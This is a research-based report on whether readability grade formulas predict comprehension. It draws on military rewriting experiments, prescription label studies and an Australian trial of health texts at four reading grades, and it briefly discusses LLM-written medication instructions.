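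The range of readers matters even more for people with low literacy. The sailors' measured reading grades ran from 6 to 16, even though the sample included some students from a remedial class, and the easiest passage was at grade 5.5. The common health target of grade 5 or 6 is therefore at the edge of the data, and a score of grade 3 or 4 is an extrapolation. Kincaid and colleagues did not report how many of the sailors came from rural areas.

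Kincaid and colleagues also knew that a writer can easily lower the grade by cutting sentences in two, whereas word length is much harder to manipulate mechanically. The Army's formula avoided this problem by leaving out sentence length. Kincaid and colleagues kept sentence length because it improved their predictions. In one related formula, adding it raised the share of variation explained from 42% to 58%. They did not test whether cutting sentences in two would help anyone understand the manuals.

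### Five experiments on rewriting

By the end of the 1970s, the US military was specifying readability grades for its manuals. About two-thirds of the states that required clear writing in consumer documents also specified a score. Thomas Duffy and Paula Kabance, who ran the tests on Navy trainees described earlier, doubted that these requirements would make documents easier to understand. *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* (Duffy and U'Ren, 1982) gives the full account of their experiments and lists Kabance under the surname U'Ren.

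They started with eight passages from the Nelson-Denny, a standard American reading test, and made three new versions of each. In the first, they replaced every word that was not on any of several lists of common words. This changed about one word in eight and cut the average length of those words from 3.18 syllables to 1.84. In the second, they used only simple sentences with no more than two phrases, adding and deleting connecting words to keep the text flowing. The third combined both changes.

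| Version | Words per sentence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.3 |
| Simpler words | 22.0 | 9.6 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 |

These grades come from the report's summary. The first three are 11.5, 10.1 and 7.3 in the detailed results, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

One passage describes Spanish soldiers creeping out of a city at night. In the original, the street "had so lately resounded to the tumult of battle", and in the simpler wording it "had so recently roared to the noise of battle". With simpler sentences, the opening becomes "The night was cloudy. A drizzling rain added to the obscurity." The rewriting also introduced a mistake that none of the formulas could have detected. The simpler wording replaces the "van", the part of an army that marches in front, with a "look-out".

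The readers were 1,169 male recruits in San Diego, where recruits were typically aged 17 to 20 and about 90% had a high school diploma. Each first took another form of the Nelson-Denny so that the researchers could compare better and weaker readers.

| Experiment | Recruits | Task | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | Look over the questions, read the passage once at 100 words per minute, then answer | Multiple choice | Simpler words raised the average from 60.0% to 63.3%; simpler sentences did not help |
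| 2 | 571 | Answer against the clock with the passage alongside | Multiple choice | Simpler words raised weaker readers' scores from 26.0% to 30.7%; simpler sentences did not help |
| 3 | 124 | Fill in every fifth word with no time limit | Cloze | No significant effect; the version with both changes scored 1.5 points above the original |
| 4 | 244 | As in experiment 1, but without seeing the questions beforehand | Multiple choice | Simpler words raised weaker readers' scores by 13%; better readers gained almost nothing |
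| 5 | No new recruits | Reanalysis of experiments 1 and 4 | Correlation across the eight passages | Harder grades went with lower scores in three of the four versions |

Some of the gains in the first two experiments were statistically significant, but Duffy and U'Ren considered them too small to matter in practice. They counted only the gain in experiment 4 as practically important.

Even that gain did not match the drop in grade. Weaker readers benefited most from simplifying words alone, which lowered the grade by less than two. Making both changes lowered it by about six but helped them less, so the version with the lowest grade was not the best one for these readers.

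In experiment 4, the weaker readers were the half of the group who read below grade 10.2. In experiment 1, the weaker half had a median reading level of grade 8.7. Many of these readers could probably have managed an ordinary newspaper, so we cannot assume that people who read at grade 4 would respond in the same way.

Simpler words helped in experiment 4 but hardly at all in the other experiments. The recruits in experiment 4 did not know what they would be asked until the passage was gone, so they had to take in and organise all of it. In the other experiments, recruits could search for an answer or work on one phrase at a time. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that simpler words leave readers with smaller pieces of information, which are easier to organise and store, but they did not test this explanation directly. If they are right, easier vocabulary should help a patient who has to remember a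 page of advice the next day more than one who looks up a single fact.

### Predicting difficulty and causing it

Experiment 5 best shows why readability scores can be both informative and misleading. Duffy and U'Ren checked whether readers had scored lower on those of the eight passages with higher Flesch–Kincaid grades. For the original versions, the correlation was −0.70 in experiment 1 and −0.57 in experiment 4. For the versions with both changes, it was stronger, at −0.77 and −0.84. It nearly vanished only in the versions with simpler words. These figures are rough because there were only eight passages.

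So the formula predicted reasonably well which passages the recruits would find harder. But when the researchers lowered the grade of every passage, the recruits' average scores barely changed. One passage went from grade 16.6 to 6.6, lower than any of the originals. If long words and sentences had been the main cause of the recruits' difficulty, changes this large should have raised scores substantially.

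Duffy and U'Ren's explanation is that good writers are usually conscientious. They use familiar words and direct sentences, but they also put things in a sensible order, give examples and explain how one point leads to the next. Easy texts therefore usually have short words, and a formula that counts short words can identify them. An editor who only shortens the words in a badly organised text doesn't fix its organisation.

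Subject matter can produce the same pattern, since texts on hard subjects tend to contain long words. Anderson and Davison cite experiments in which researchers changed what children knew instead of the text. Jenkins and colleagues taught children the meanings of 12 difficult words in a short story. The children learned the words but did no better than untaught children at retelling the story or filling in words deleted from it. Beck and colleagues improved comprehension by teaching vocabulary, but it took 75 half-hour lessons on 108 words.

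Freebody and Anderson tried the reverse, making school texts harder by replacing up to a third of the content words with difficult synonyms, such as "pulverize" for "grind". Across this and three similar studies, vocabulary difficulty accounted for an average of only 4% of the variation in comprehension. All the readers were schoolchildren reading about school subjects. Understanding a page about chemotherapy might depend on a few key words, and explaining those could help readers a lot.

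George Klare, whose count of 36 rewriting experiments appeared earlier, accepted the basic distinction in a talk at a 1978 military workshop, printed in Curran (1980), *Tri-Service Literacy and Readability*. He said a formula needs only an "index" variable to predict difficulty, something easy to count that goes along with comprehension, but a writer who wants to produce readable text has to change something that causes the difficulty. As an example of how well an index can predict, he cited a formula that used only the share of one-syllable words and the number of sentences per 100 words. Its results correlated at 0.90 with cloze scores, and at 0.88 when tested again.

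The predictions are not always that good. *Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) describes a 1957 study in which 171 naval cadets rated how understandable nine sets of test instructions were. It reports a correlation of −0.65 between these ratings and Flesch Reading Ease, meaning that the cadets tended to find the supposedly easier instructions harder to understand. However, the ratings are not comprehension scores, and nine texts are very few.

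### Klare's reply to the null results

After reviewing the 36 experiments in detail, Klare argued that a lower grade level improves comprehension only under some conditions. Highly motivated readers may work hard enough to understand the harder version. Readers who know the subject may not need the help, and most people can get through a difficult text if they have plenty of time. He also expected little effect unless the rewriter changed both words and sentences, and by enough to take the text from above the readers' level to below it.

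In one experiment, motivation seems to have reduced the benefit of easier writing without removing it. Warren Fass and Gary Schumacher gave 160 college freshmen either an easier version of a passage about enzymes, with a Reading Ease score of 61, or a harder one, with a score of 31. They promised half the students that the five highest scorers would get five dollars each. Among students who weren't offered the prize, those who read the easier version answered about 2.0 more of the 15 questions correctly than those who read the harder one. Among students who were offered it, the gap was about 1.2 questions, which is more than half as large but was not statistically significant.

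Prior knowledge can also hide the effect of readability, sometimes because of a flaw in the test. Eileen Entin and Klare found almost no correlation between Reading Ease and multiple-choice scores on seven Nelson-Denny passages. They then gave the questions to 50 other students who had not seen the passages. These students did better on several questions than those who had read the passages. When Entin and Klare subtracted these students' "prior knowledge" scores, the correlation rose to between 0.41 and 0.44.

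This casts doubt on Duffy and U'Ren's results, because they used a different form of the same test. They answered that experiment 3 also found no benefit with cloze tests, which do not depend on the choice of questions, and that scores in experiment 5 would not have followed the passages' grades if the questions had been worthless. These are good answers, but a partly flawed test could still make a real benefit look smaller than it was.

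Duffy and U'Ren maintained that their experiments "met every requirement" of Klare's account. For the most part this is fair, at least for experiment 2:

| Klare's condition | How far experiment 2 met it |
|---|---|
| Low motivation | Probably; the recruits had no special reason to try hard, but nobody measured their motivation |
| Unfamiliar subject | Mostly; the passages were on general topics, but some questions may have been answerable without them |
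| Little time | Yes; half the recruits answered none of the last ten questions |
| Changes to both words and sentences | Yes |
| A large change that crosses the readers' level | Yes; for the weakest group, from about three grades above their level to about two below |

Experiments 1 and 4 did not meet the time condition, because reading at 100 words per minute is slow. Yet experiment 4 produced the largest benefit, so time pressure cannot fully explain the effect. Having to remember the passage seems to have mattered more.

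Other researchers also struggled to show that simpler text improves comprehension. Coleman lengthened the sentences in part of a psychology textbook to an average of 38.6 words in one version and shortened them to 15.4 in another, and the difference in comprehension was only marginally significant. Siegel and colleagues lowered technical material by 3.5 grades and found a marginal benefit in one of three experiments. Klare himself worked on a study that found no effect even when the simplified text was four grades below the participants' reading level. Much later, *No Effect of Writing Advice on Reading Comprehension* (Balling, 2018) reported a null result, as did the Australian trial by Mac and colleagues, which tested lower grades in health texts.

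Published work alone gives too favorable a picture. Of the 36 experiments in Klare's 1976 collection, 27 came from theses and dissertations, including all 11 that found no effect. Of the nine published experiments, six had positive results and three had mixed results.

Like DuBay, I think the better objection to the Navy experiments would be that the rewriting was bad, but anyone who makes that objection concedes a good deal.

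Duffy and U'Ren revised the passages by following strict rules about words and sentences, as a writer told to reach grade 6 might do. These rules achieved little, but the study did not test what a skilled editor could have done with the same passages. Klare had always warned against writing to the formula.

Duffy and U'Ren also made an exception for extreme cases. They thought simplification could work when readers do not know a large share of the words, the sentences are very complex and the task is more than looking something up. A person with limited reading skills who is reading a hospital consent form may well be in that situation, which none of the five experiments tested.

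### Adapted texts that became harder

Simplification can also do harm. Davison and Kantor (1982) compared four texts written mainly for adults with versions that publishers had adapted for less skilled readers. Some changes, such as splitting complex sentences and replacing words, seemed intended to reach a certain grade level, and some of these made the text harder to understand. The adaptations worked best where the adaptor had thought carefully about the order of ideas and what readers already knew. Davison and Kantor based these findings on a close analysis of the texts and called for experiments to find out what makes a text readable.

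Bruce and colleagues give an example from an earlier report by the same group. In the original sentence, a burned tree will heal its wounds "by growing new bark over the burned part". The adaptor ended the sentence after "wounds" and added a new one, "It will grow new bark over the burned part." By my count of the words and syllables, this lowers the Flesch–Kincaid grade from about 8.3 to 3.3.

The version that scores five grades lower leaves out the word "by", so readers have to work out that growing bark is how the tree heals.

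Health texts often link an instruction to its reason. "Take this tablet with food because it can upset your stomach" makes that link explicit, but "Take this tablet with food. It can upset your stomach" leaves it unclear whether the tablet or the food can cause the upset.

In *Readability Formulas May Be Dangerous to Your Textbooks*, Armbruster, Osborn and Davison (1985) wrote two explanations of why the pores in leaves close at night. The first reads like a list of facts, with sentences averaging about 6 words. The second averages about 13 words and uses "because", "thus" and "consequently" to show cause and effect. A readability formula would rate the first as easier to read. However, the second also includes an extra fact, that the plant goes on producing carbon dioxide in the dark. Armbruster and colleagues did not test either version on pupils.

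Anderson and Davison summarise studies by other researchers who did test readers. Irwin showed that fifth-graders and college students understood cause and effect better when a text included the connecting word, at least where the cause could have run either way. Beck and colleagues revised two stories for third-graders by clearing up vague pronouns and explaining how events were related. The revisions raised the stories' grade level by one, and both skilled and less skilled readers remembered more of the central events.

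The Charrows' research on jury instructions suggests the same for adults. Besides the successful rewrite described earlier, they tested a set with shorter words and sentences to improve the readability score. People recalled no more of this set than of the originals, and sometimes less. The successful rewrite had about the same readability level as the originals. In one case the old and new sentences were both 17 words long, but the new one said plainly that the injured person had "actually helped cause his own injury".

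Long sentences may still be a problem for the weakest readers. Anderson and Davison describe a then-unpublished study by Davison, Wilson and Hermon in which seventh-graders, except for the bottom third, understood texts with long sentences as well as texts with short ones. Irwin and Pulver found no such difference between good and poor readers. The evidence is too mixed to justify advising editors to stop shortening sentences for poor readers, but it is a reason to keep the word "because" when shortening them.

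One small test did involve adults with low literacy. In the UXmatters guide, a writer recalls revising an apartment lease for low-income tenants and changing the heading "Security Deposit" to "Promise Money". Every formula rated the new heading easier. The writer took both versions to a community centre and found that, unlike most of the other changes, this one did not work. Tenants who struggle to read may still know the term "security deposit" because they have had to pay one.

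Bruce and colleagues conclude that readability formulas are valid only for "honestly written" text, meaning text written to communicate rather than to satisfy a formula. A chatbot's ordinary answer meets that condition, but it no longer does if someone tells the chatbot to write at grade 6 or keeps revising the prompt until the calculator shows a 6. The grade is then weaker evidence that anyone will understand the answer.

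## Prescription labels that score as easy and are misread

The instruction on a pill bottle is among the shortest and plainest of medical texts, so it is a good test of whether short words and sentences are enough. In a 2006 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Terry Davis, Michael Wolf and colleagues tested how well 395 patients understood five such labels. The patients were English speakers aged 19 to 85, recruited in the waiting rooms of three US primary care clinics (Lin, *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions*, 2007). The clinics were urban and most of their patients were very poor (AHRQ PSNet, *Literacy and misunderstanding prescription drug labels*, 2011), so the results may not apply to rural readers.

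Interviewers showed each patient five labelled bottles and asked how they would take each medicine. Three doctors who knew nothing about the patients marked the answers. A correct answer had to include the dose, the timing and any duration on the label. The doctors disagreed about 147 of the 1,975 answers, and a second panel settled those by majority vote.

The patients then took the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM), which tests whether people can pronounce 66 medical words, not whether they know their meanings. MDedge's *Low Literacy Limits Label Comprehension* reports that 75 patients scored in the low-literacy range (grade 6 or below) and 114 in the marginal range (grade 7 or 8). The other 206 read at grade 9 or above.

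The percentages below come from *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* (Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues, 2021), a review of 28 studies. The Flesch–Kincaid grades were calculated for this report from the wording of the labels.

| Label | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Correct, low literacy | Correct, marginal | Correct, grade 9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
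| Take one tablet by mouth once each day | 0.8 | 86.7% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
| Take one tablet in the morning and one at 5 p.m. | 3.7 | 82.7% | 91.2% | 91.3% |
| Take two tablets by mouth twice daily | 2.3 | 70.7% | 84.1% | 89.4% |
| Take one teaspoonful by mouth three times daily | 3.8 | 58.7% | 65.5% | 82.6% |
| Take one tablet by mouth twice daily for seven days | 3.7 | 52.0% | 66.4% | 73.0% |

All five labels score below grade 4, yet 38% of the patients who read at grade 9 or above got at least one wrong, as did 51% of those with marginal literacy and 63% of those with low literacy.

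The label with the lowest grade got the most correct answers. But the second and last labels have almost the same grade, and 83% of low-literacy patients understood the second while 52% understood the last. Strict marking may account for some of that gap, because the last label includes a duration that patients could leave out of their answers. A patient who answered only "Take it for 7 days" may have understood more of the label than that.

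About half of the wrong answers had the wrong dose. In 22% of the wrong answers about the teaspoon label, for a child's antibiotic, readers mistook the teaspoon for a tablespoon, which holds three times as much. Maghroudi and colleagues also report that 70% of the weakest readers could not recognise and pronounce "teaspoonful", and 35% could not manage "dose", which has only one syllable.

After adjusting for age, education and other factors, the researchers found that low-literacy patients were 2.3 times as likely to misunderstand a label as those who read at grade 9 or above. Dean Schillinger, a doctor who wrote an accompanying editorial, objected that the study had not accounted for eyesight or cognitive function, either of which could make both a word list and a label hard to read. He did not think this weakened the basic finding that many patients misunderstand labels.

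### Repeating the instruction and counting out the pills

The label "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily" was for the cough medicine guaifenesin. Among low-literacy patients, 71% could say how to take it. Interviewers then asked the patients who had answered correctly to show how many pills they would take in one day. Only 35% of low-literacy patients counted out the correct number, four, compared with 63% of those with marginal literacy and 80% of those who read at grade 9 or above.

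The 35% appears to be a share of all 75 low-literacy patients, not of the 53 who stated the instruction correctly, because 26 out of 75 is 35% and no whole number out of 53 rounds to that figure. So about half of the low-literacy patients who could state the instruction could also carry it out. If the other percentages are also shares of everyone in each group, the figure was about three-quarters for patients with marginal literacy and nine-tenths for the strongest readers.

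The Patient Care Online article *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients* gives the one-third figure for patients "of mixed literacy", but it applies only to the weakest readers.

It is less clear why so many people failed the count. They had to multiply two by two, so weak arithmetic could partly explain it. Wolf blamed awkward wording, and told Northwestern University (2006) that people who can read a label may still fail to interpret it. Some patients may also have shown the interviewer a single dose by mistake and might have taken the right amount at home, but the researchers did not check what anyone took.

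*Health Literacy and Prescribing*, an article for family doctors, recommends teach-back (asking patients to explain the instructions in their own words) for new prescriptions. The result above suggests that a patient could explain the instruction correctly and still get the number of pills wrong, so it seems safer to ask them to count out the pills as well.

### Scoring a clearer version

A pharmacist could instead write "Take 2 pills in the morning and 2 pills in the evening." The daily total is the same, but patients no longer have to work out what "twice daily" means. The original has 7 words and 9 syllables, and the new version has 12 words and 14 syllables:

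Original: 0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × (9 ÷ 7) − 15.59 ≈ 2.3

New version: 0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × (14 ÷ 12) − 15.59 ≈ 2.9

The clearer version scores as slightly harder on Flesch–Kincaid but easier on Flesch Reading Ease (about 96, against 91 for the original). SMOG scores them the same because neither has a three-syllable word. These differences are small, so it is fairer to say that the formulas barely respond to the change than that they rank the versions backwards.

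Patients did notice it. The National Academies' workshop summary, *Standardizing medication labels*, includes results that Davis presented under the title "Readability does not equal clarity". The summary does not name the formula behind her grades. They are about four grade levels higher than the Flesch–Kincaid grades but rank the three versions in the same order.

| Wording | Davis's grade | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Understood, high literacy | Understood, low literacy |
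|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 2 tablets by mouth twice daily | 6 | 2.3 | 71% | 33% |
| Take 2 pills in the morning and 2 pills in the evening | 7 | 2.9 | 92% | 76% |
| Take 2 pills by mouth at 8 am and 2 pills at 6 pm | 8 | 3.4 | 90% | 76% |

More than twice as many low-literacy patients understood the new versions, which have higher reading grade levels. The new versions give explicit times, but they also say "pills" instead of "tablets", so the times may not explain all of the improvement.

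Nobody designed readability formulas for a seven-word sentence, where one extra syllable adds 1.7 grades to a Flesch–Kincaid score. The labels therefore show that short, familiar words are not enough for understanding, but they are weak evidence of how well a formula works on a full page. However, a full page of health advice may contain a line like these. Since the formulas average over the whole text, the page could score very well even if patients misread its one line about dosing.

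### Eight warning labels

Another study from the same group found more support for the formulas. In *Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels* (2006), Davis, Wolf and colleagues asked 251 patients at a public hospital clinic in Shreveport, Louisiana, what eight warning stickers meant. They graded the stickers with Lexile, a readability measure based on sentence length and how common the words are. They again tested patients' reading with REALM, and 74 read at grade 6 or below. The table shortens some of the warnings.

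| Warning | Lexile grade | Correct, grade 6 or below | Correct, grade 9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take with food | Beginner | 78% | 86% |
| For external use only | Below 1 | 8% | 78% |
| Take with plenty of water | 4 | 37% | 66% |
| Do not chew or crush, swallow whole | 5 | 46% | 78% |
| Refrigerate, shake well, discard after (date) | 7 | 8% | 22% |
| Do not drink alcoholic beverages | 8 | 42% | 60% |
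| No dairy products, antacids or iron within 1 hour | 10 | 0% | 14% |
| Avoid prolonged exposure to sunlight | 12 | 4% | 35% |

Overall, the odds that patients misread a warning were about 13 times as high for warnings that scored at grade 8 or above as for those at grade 3 or below. This supports using a readability formula to rank texts, even very short ones.

Lexile scores ranked the warnings less well for the weakest readers. The table's figures give a rank correlation between Lexile scores and wrong answers of about 0.84 for patients who read at grade 9 or above and 0.66 for those at grade 6 or below, though these numbers are rough because there are only eight warnings. Most of the difference comes from "For external use only", which uses short words but does not tell the patient what to do. It scores below grade 1, but only 8% of the weakest readers understood it.

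The number of steps also seems to matter. The warning about alcohol scores at a slightly higher grade level than "Refrigerate, shake well, discard after", but five times as many of the weakest readers understood it. Davis and colleagues concluded that health information should score below grade 6, a standard that "For external use only" already meets.

### Instructions that name the time of day

Davis and colleagues tested explicit times more widely in 2009, with 359 adults and ten labels. Patients understood 89% of instructions that named parts of the day, such as morning and evening. They understood 77% of those with clock times, 61% of those that gave a number of times per day and 53% of those with hourly intervals. Low-literacy patients made more mistakes than others even with explicit wording.

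Hourly intervals can be hard to understand. Maghroudi and colleagues describe a 1982 study in which only 22% of 37 older patients interpreted "one tablet every 6 hours" as four tablets a day. Some of the others may have assumed they should not wake up for a dose. But a 1992 survey of 321 consumers favoured "every 8 hours" over "3 times daily", so the evidence on intervals is mixed.

The Universal Medication Schedule grew out of the use of explicit times and has four standard times for taking pills: morning, noon, evening and bedtime. It also addresses inconsistent prescribing, since one survey presented at the workshop found that prescribers wrote "take one pill a day" in 44 different ways. The schedule would also help people who take several medicines. In one study, researchers gave 464 adults seven bottles and asked them to plan a day's doses. Nearly a third planned to take pills seven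 or more times a day, and 79% did not realise they could take an "every 12 hours" medicine together with a "twice daily" one.

At the workshop, the physician Alastair Wood cited a then-unpublished study by Wolf and colleagues in which the schedule had produced "five times better comprehension" among 500 patients. The results published in 2011 showed a smaller improvement. Patients were 1.33 times as likely to interpret the new instructions correctly, and the improvement was slightly larger among those with low literacy. Adding a picture of the doses made understanding a little worse.

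Smaller trials of explicit instructions have had mixed results. In one with 94 participants, those whose REALM scores showed limited literacy understood 91% of the explicit instructions and 66% of the standard ones. But in a trial with 193 women, "at 7 am and 7 pm" did no better than "every 12 hours" for a liquid medicine. A pilot trial with 76 hospital patients also found no significant benefit, even among those with limited health literacy as measured by the Newest Vital Sign, a test based on a food label. *Developing and user testing new pharmacy label formats* reports that 60 consumers could find and understand the dosage satisfactorily in every new format tested, explicit or not.

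Most of these trials also changed several things at once, such as numerals, layout and vocabulary. Explicit times probably help, but it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from them alone.

### From understanding to taking the medicine

In *A Patient-Centered Prescription Drug Label to Promote Appropriate Medication Use and Adherence*, Wolf, Davis and colleagues (2016) tested the schedule on patients' own medicines. They randomly assigned 845 people with diabetes or high blood pressure, from eight clinics for poor patients in northern Virginia, to the usual labels or new ones. The new labels had the four standard times, larger print, more white space and a picture of the doses.

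After nine months, 85.9% of patients with the new labels could correctly describe how to take all their medicines, compared with 77.4% of those with standard labels. The benefit was clear only among English speakers. Adherence measured by pill count did not improve significantly (33.8% with the new labels and 28.0% with the standard ones). Patients' reports again differed widely from their behavior. Across both groups, 82.5% said they took their pills correctly, but only 30.8% had the right number left.

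The new labels seemed to improve adherence among patients whose scores on REALM or a similar Spanish test showed limited literacy. Their odds of a correct pill count were about five times as high as with standard labels, but the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 22.37, so the true effect could be tiny. The researchers also lost touch with more than half of the English speakers by nine months.

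The trial was an imperfect test of explicit dosing times. Three-quarters of the medicines were once-a-day pills, which leave little to misinterpret, and over 90% were refills that patients already knew how to take. A later study did link patient-centred labels to better adherence, according to Drug Topics' *Can Patient-Centered Prescription Labels Increase Medication Adherence?* (2023).

### Medicine instructions written by AI

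Ayre and colleagues apply this research to hospital discharge letters that an LLM has rewritten. They recommend checking more than readability and suggest the Universal Medication Schedule as a format for medicine instructions. They also say the schedule can improve adherence, but the 2009 study they cite measured only understanding. Their advice still seems sound. A developer could add the schedule to a prompt and easily check whether the LLM had followed it.

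LLMs can also write simple instructions that are wrong. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* (Reis, Albergaria and colleagues, 2026), 62 Brazilian doctors, nurses and dentists rated instructions from ChatGPT-4.0 and two versions of Llama, an open model from Meta. One version of Llama could consult official medicine leaflets. ChatGPT scored 7.05 out of 8 for simple language, against 5.44 for the Llama with leaflets. But in 15 of 66 ratings, the raters thought ChatGPT's instructions could lead to incorrect use, compared with 19 for each version of Llama. The difference was not significant. No patients took part, so the study could not show whether patients would misread correct instructions.

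The label studies did not cover advice on when to seek help. The closest figures Ayre and colleagues give are for patients leaving emergency departments, where 47% correctly recalled spoken discharge advice and 58% correctly recalled written advice. Those figures measure memory, whereas someone at home can reread a chatbot's answer. That person may still have to decide whether their own pain is "severe", and readability formulas don't measure whether they can.

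## The Australian trial of health texts at four reading grades

Full pages of advice are a fairer test of readability formulas than medicine labels, which are too short for the formulas to measure well. In the Readability Study, Mac and colleagues gave 2,235 Australian adults the same information about two painful conditions at one of four SMOG grades, then tested their knowledge. People who read the grade 8 version did no better than those who read the grade 14 version.

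Many earlier trials of simplified health information compared only two versions of a text, between 2 and 13 grades apart. Mac and colleagues compared four versions, changing as little as they could besides the grade. Their trial, which ran online from 31 July to 20 September 2023, therefore tested whether lowering the grade of the kind of text that health services publish helps people understand it.

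### Making four versions of one text

The researchers made a text on sciatica, which is pain that runs from the lower back down the leg, and a text on osteoarthritis of the knee. They based these on two patient guides from the medical reference publisher UpToDate, one on low back pain and one on treating osteoarthritis. Each text described the condition, its symptoms, the treatment options and how well those options work.

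The researchers first adjusted the texts slightly so that the texts scored at grade 14 and clearly covered the material to be tested. They then simplified them to grades 12, 10 and 8 by shortening sentences, replacing words of three or more syllables with shorter ones, and turning some passages into bullet points. They kept the key messages, length, tone and font size the same and added no pictures.

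These edits were substantial. According to the SMOG equation, a grade 14 text has about 121 long words in 30 sentences, or four per sentence, while a grade 8 text has about 25, or fewer than one per sentence. Splitting sentences can account for part of the drop. If an editor cut every sentence of the grade 14 text in half and changed no words, 30 sentences would contain about 60 long words, and the score would fall to:

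3 + √60 ≈ 10.7

To get from there to grade 8, the editor would have to replace or remove more than half of the remaining long words.

The grades are also more trustworthy than most because Mac and colleagues calculated them with their own laboratory's Health Literacy Editor, one of the two programs that did well on SMOG in their comparison of calculators.

### Fourteen questions

The knowledge test had seven questions on each condition. The researchers adapted four from published questionnaires, one for people deciding how to treat a herniated disc and one on knowledge of osteoarthritis. They wrote the other three based on the key messages of the text. The sciatica questions included whether exercise can ease sciatic pain and whether doctors recommend imaging for most people with the condition. The researchers tried out the texts and questions on consumers and specialists beforehand, partly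 to make sure the test was neither too easy nor too hard.

The questions seem to have been about the right difficulty. After reading, people answered about 56% of the published questions correctly and, judging by the difference between the two sets of averages, about 75% of those written for the trial. This left plenty of room for a clearer text to raise the scores.

Participants also answered the eight published questions before reading. On average, they got 3.3 right before and about 4.5 after, and the gain was nearly the same at every reading grade. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice. Before reading, participants averaged 2.0 on the four true-or-false questions about knees, the score expected from guessing.

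### No gain from grade 14 to grade 8

| SMOG grade | Long words in 30 sentences, from the equation | Readers | Knowledge (out of 14) | Perceived ease (out of 7) | Trust (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 | 566 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 49 | 556 | 9.1 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 81 | 557 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| 14 | 121 | 556 | 9.1 | 5.7 | 8.4 |

After Mac and colleagues adjusted for age, education, language, health literacy and prior knowledge, people who read the grade 14 texts scored 0.08 points lower than those who read the grade 8 texts (95% confidence interval 0.35 points lower to 0.19 points higher). The easier wording therefore probably helped the average reader by no more than about a third of a question, if at all.

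A few of the published figures are inconsistent. The grade 14 group did slightly better than the grade 8 group in the plain averages but slightly worse in the unadjusted regression. The p-value for the overall comparison, 0.06, also looks too small for four averages this close together. These are probably errors in preparing the tables, and none of them suggests a benefit large enough to matter.

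Knowledge scores varied far more with readers' health literacy than with the grade of the text. People who scored low on the medicine-label test got an average of 2.1 fewer knowledge questions right than people who scored high, and the middle group got 1.1 fewer. These gaps and the group sizes imply average scores of about 9.9 for high health literacy and 7.7 for low.

The researchers found no sign that easier texts narrowed the gap. People with low health literacy had similar scores at all four grades. Even with a text at grade 8, the Australian target, they answered only about 55% of the questions correctly.

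People scored about 0.4 points higher for each extra ten years of age. Those who said they knew little about the two conditions also scored slightly higher than those who said they knew a lot, by 0.3 points for sciatica and 0.5 for knee osteoarthritis. This is another reason not to rely on what people say about their own understanding.

Readers did not find the grade 8 texts noticeably easier than the grade 14 texts, which is surprising because the grade 14 texts had nearly five times as many long words per sentence. One possible reason is that each person saw only one grade and had nothing to compare it with. Someone used to dense official letters might give a clear grade 14 text a 6 out of 7.

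Ratings of trust and usefulness did not differ either, so the shorter words seem to have done no harm in this trial. Writers sometimes worry that educated readers will find plain wording childish or unreliable, a risk Mac and colleagues had considered.

### How much this says about weak readers

The participants came from Dynata, a market research company whose panel members earn points for taking surveys. Of the 2,235 people, 47% had a university degree and only 1.5% had no school or other qualification. About 93% spoke English at home and 60% were under 40. The published description of the participants does not include whether they lived in urban or rural areas, so we cannot draw conclusions from the trial about rural readers in particular.

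The procedure may also have screened out people who read poorly. Participants had to be able to read English, promise to give thoughtful answers and pass an attention check. Because the check has to be read, a poor reader may fail it despite trying hard. The researchers excluded 404 of the 2,639 people who entered the trial because their responses were incomplete or invalid.

Peter Liu, who summarised the trial for clinicians on the website JournalFeed, called the results generally good news because clinicians can concentrate on clarity, accuracy and empathy instead of writing to a specific grade. He also called the setting contrived and warned that the findings do not easily apply to patients who read less well than the participants. This limitation makes the results much less reassuring, since grade targets exist mainly to help weak readers.

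The trial included 631 people with low health literacy on the medicine-label test, more than in most trials on this subject. About 150 of them read the text at each grade, so the comparison between grades 8 and 14 has a margin of error of roughly 0.6 of a question either way. This is precise enough to rule out a large benefit for this group, but the trial could have missed a modest one. Only 209 people had inadequate health literacy by self-report, and for them the margin is about one question.

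It is also unclear how many of the 631 read poorly. A panel member who clicks through a survey to earn points will do badly on both the medicine label and the knowledge test, however easy the text is. If the low group included many such people, easier text would appear to help poor readers less than it does. The attention check should have caught some of them.

Mac and colleagues suggest that participants may have had little motivation, because the advice was hypothetical for them. A newly diagnosed patient has more reason to read closely. This is a fair concern, but it's hard to say which way it would change the result. If George Klare was right that highly motivated readers get through difficult text, easier wording should have helped these less motivated participants more than it would help patients, unless they had too little motivation to read either version.

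A more serious limit is that no text scored below grade 8. Mac and colleagues accept that a difference might appear at lower levels, such as grade 5 or 6.

The starting texts may also have affected the results. All four versions kept the content of UpToDate's patient guides, with only small changes to how they were organised. If comprehension depends mostly on good organisation, as Thomas Duffy and his colleague concluded from the Navy experiments, then even people given the grade 14 version already had most of what they needed. Revising an insurance letter or a hospital consent form might help readers more, though perhaps not by shortening the words.

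### Trials in which the simpler version did help

The Australian result is at odds with most earlier research. Mac and colleagues cite seven studies in which simplified health information improved comprehension. In a systematic review, Dunnett, Holkham and colleagues (2025) also found that simplified material was associated with better understanding. Most of the studies they reviewed had simplified the language, restructured the format or improved the visuals. However, effects on behaviour and health were mixed, and the studies were generally of low quality.

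These findings do not necessarily contradict the Australian trial, because the simplified texts usually differed in much more than grade. In a 2012 trial of consent forms for medical research, Benatar and colleagues found that people understood a grade 10 form better than the standard grade 12 form, but the researchers had also changed the content and added diagrams and tables. The two-grade drop seems unlikely to explain the improvement, since a six-grade drop made no difference in Australia.

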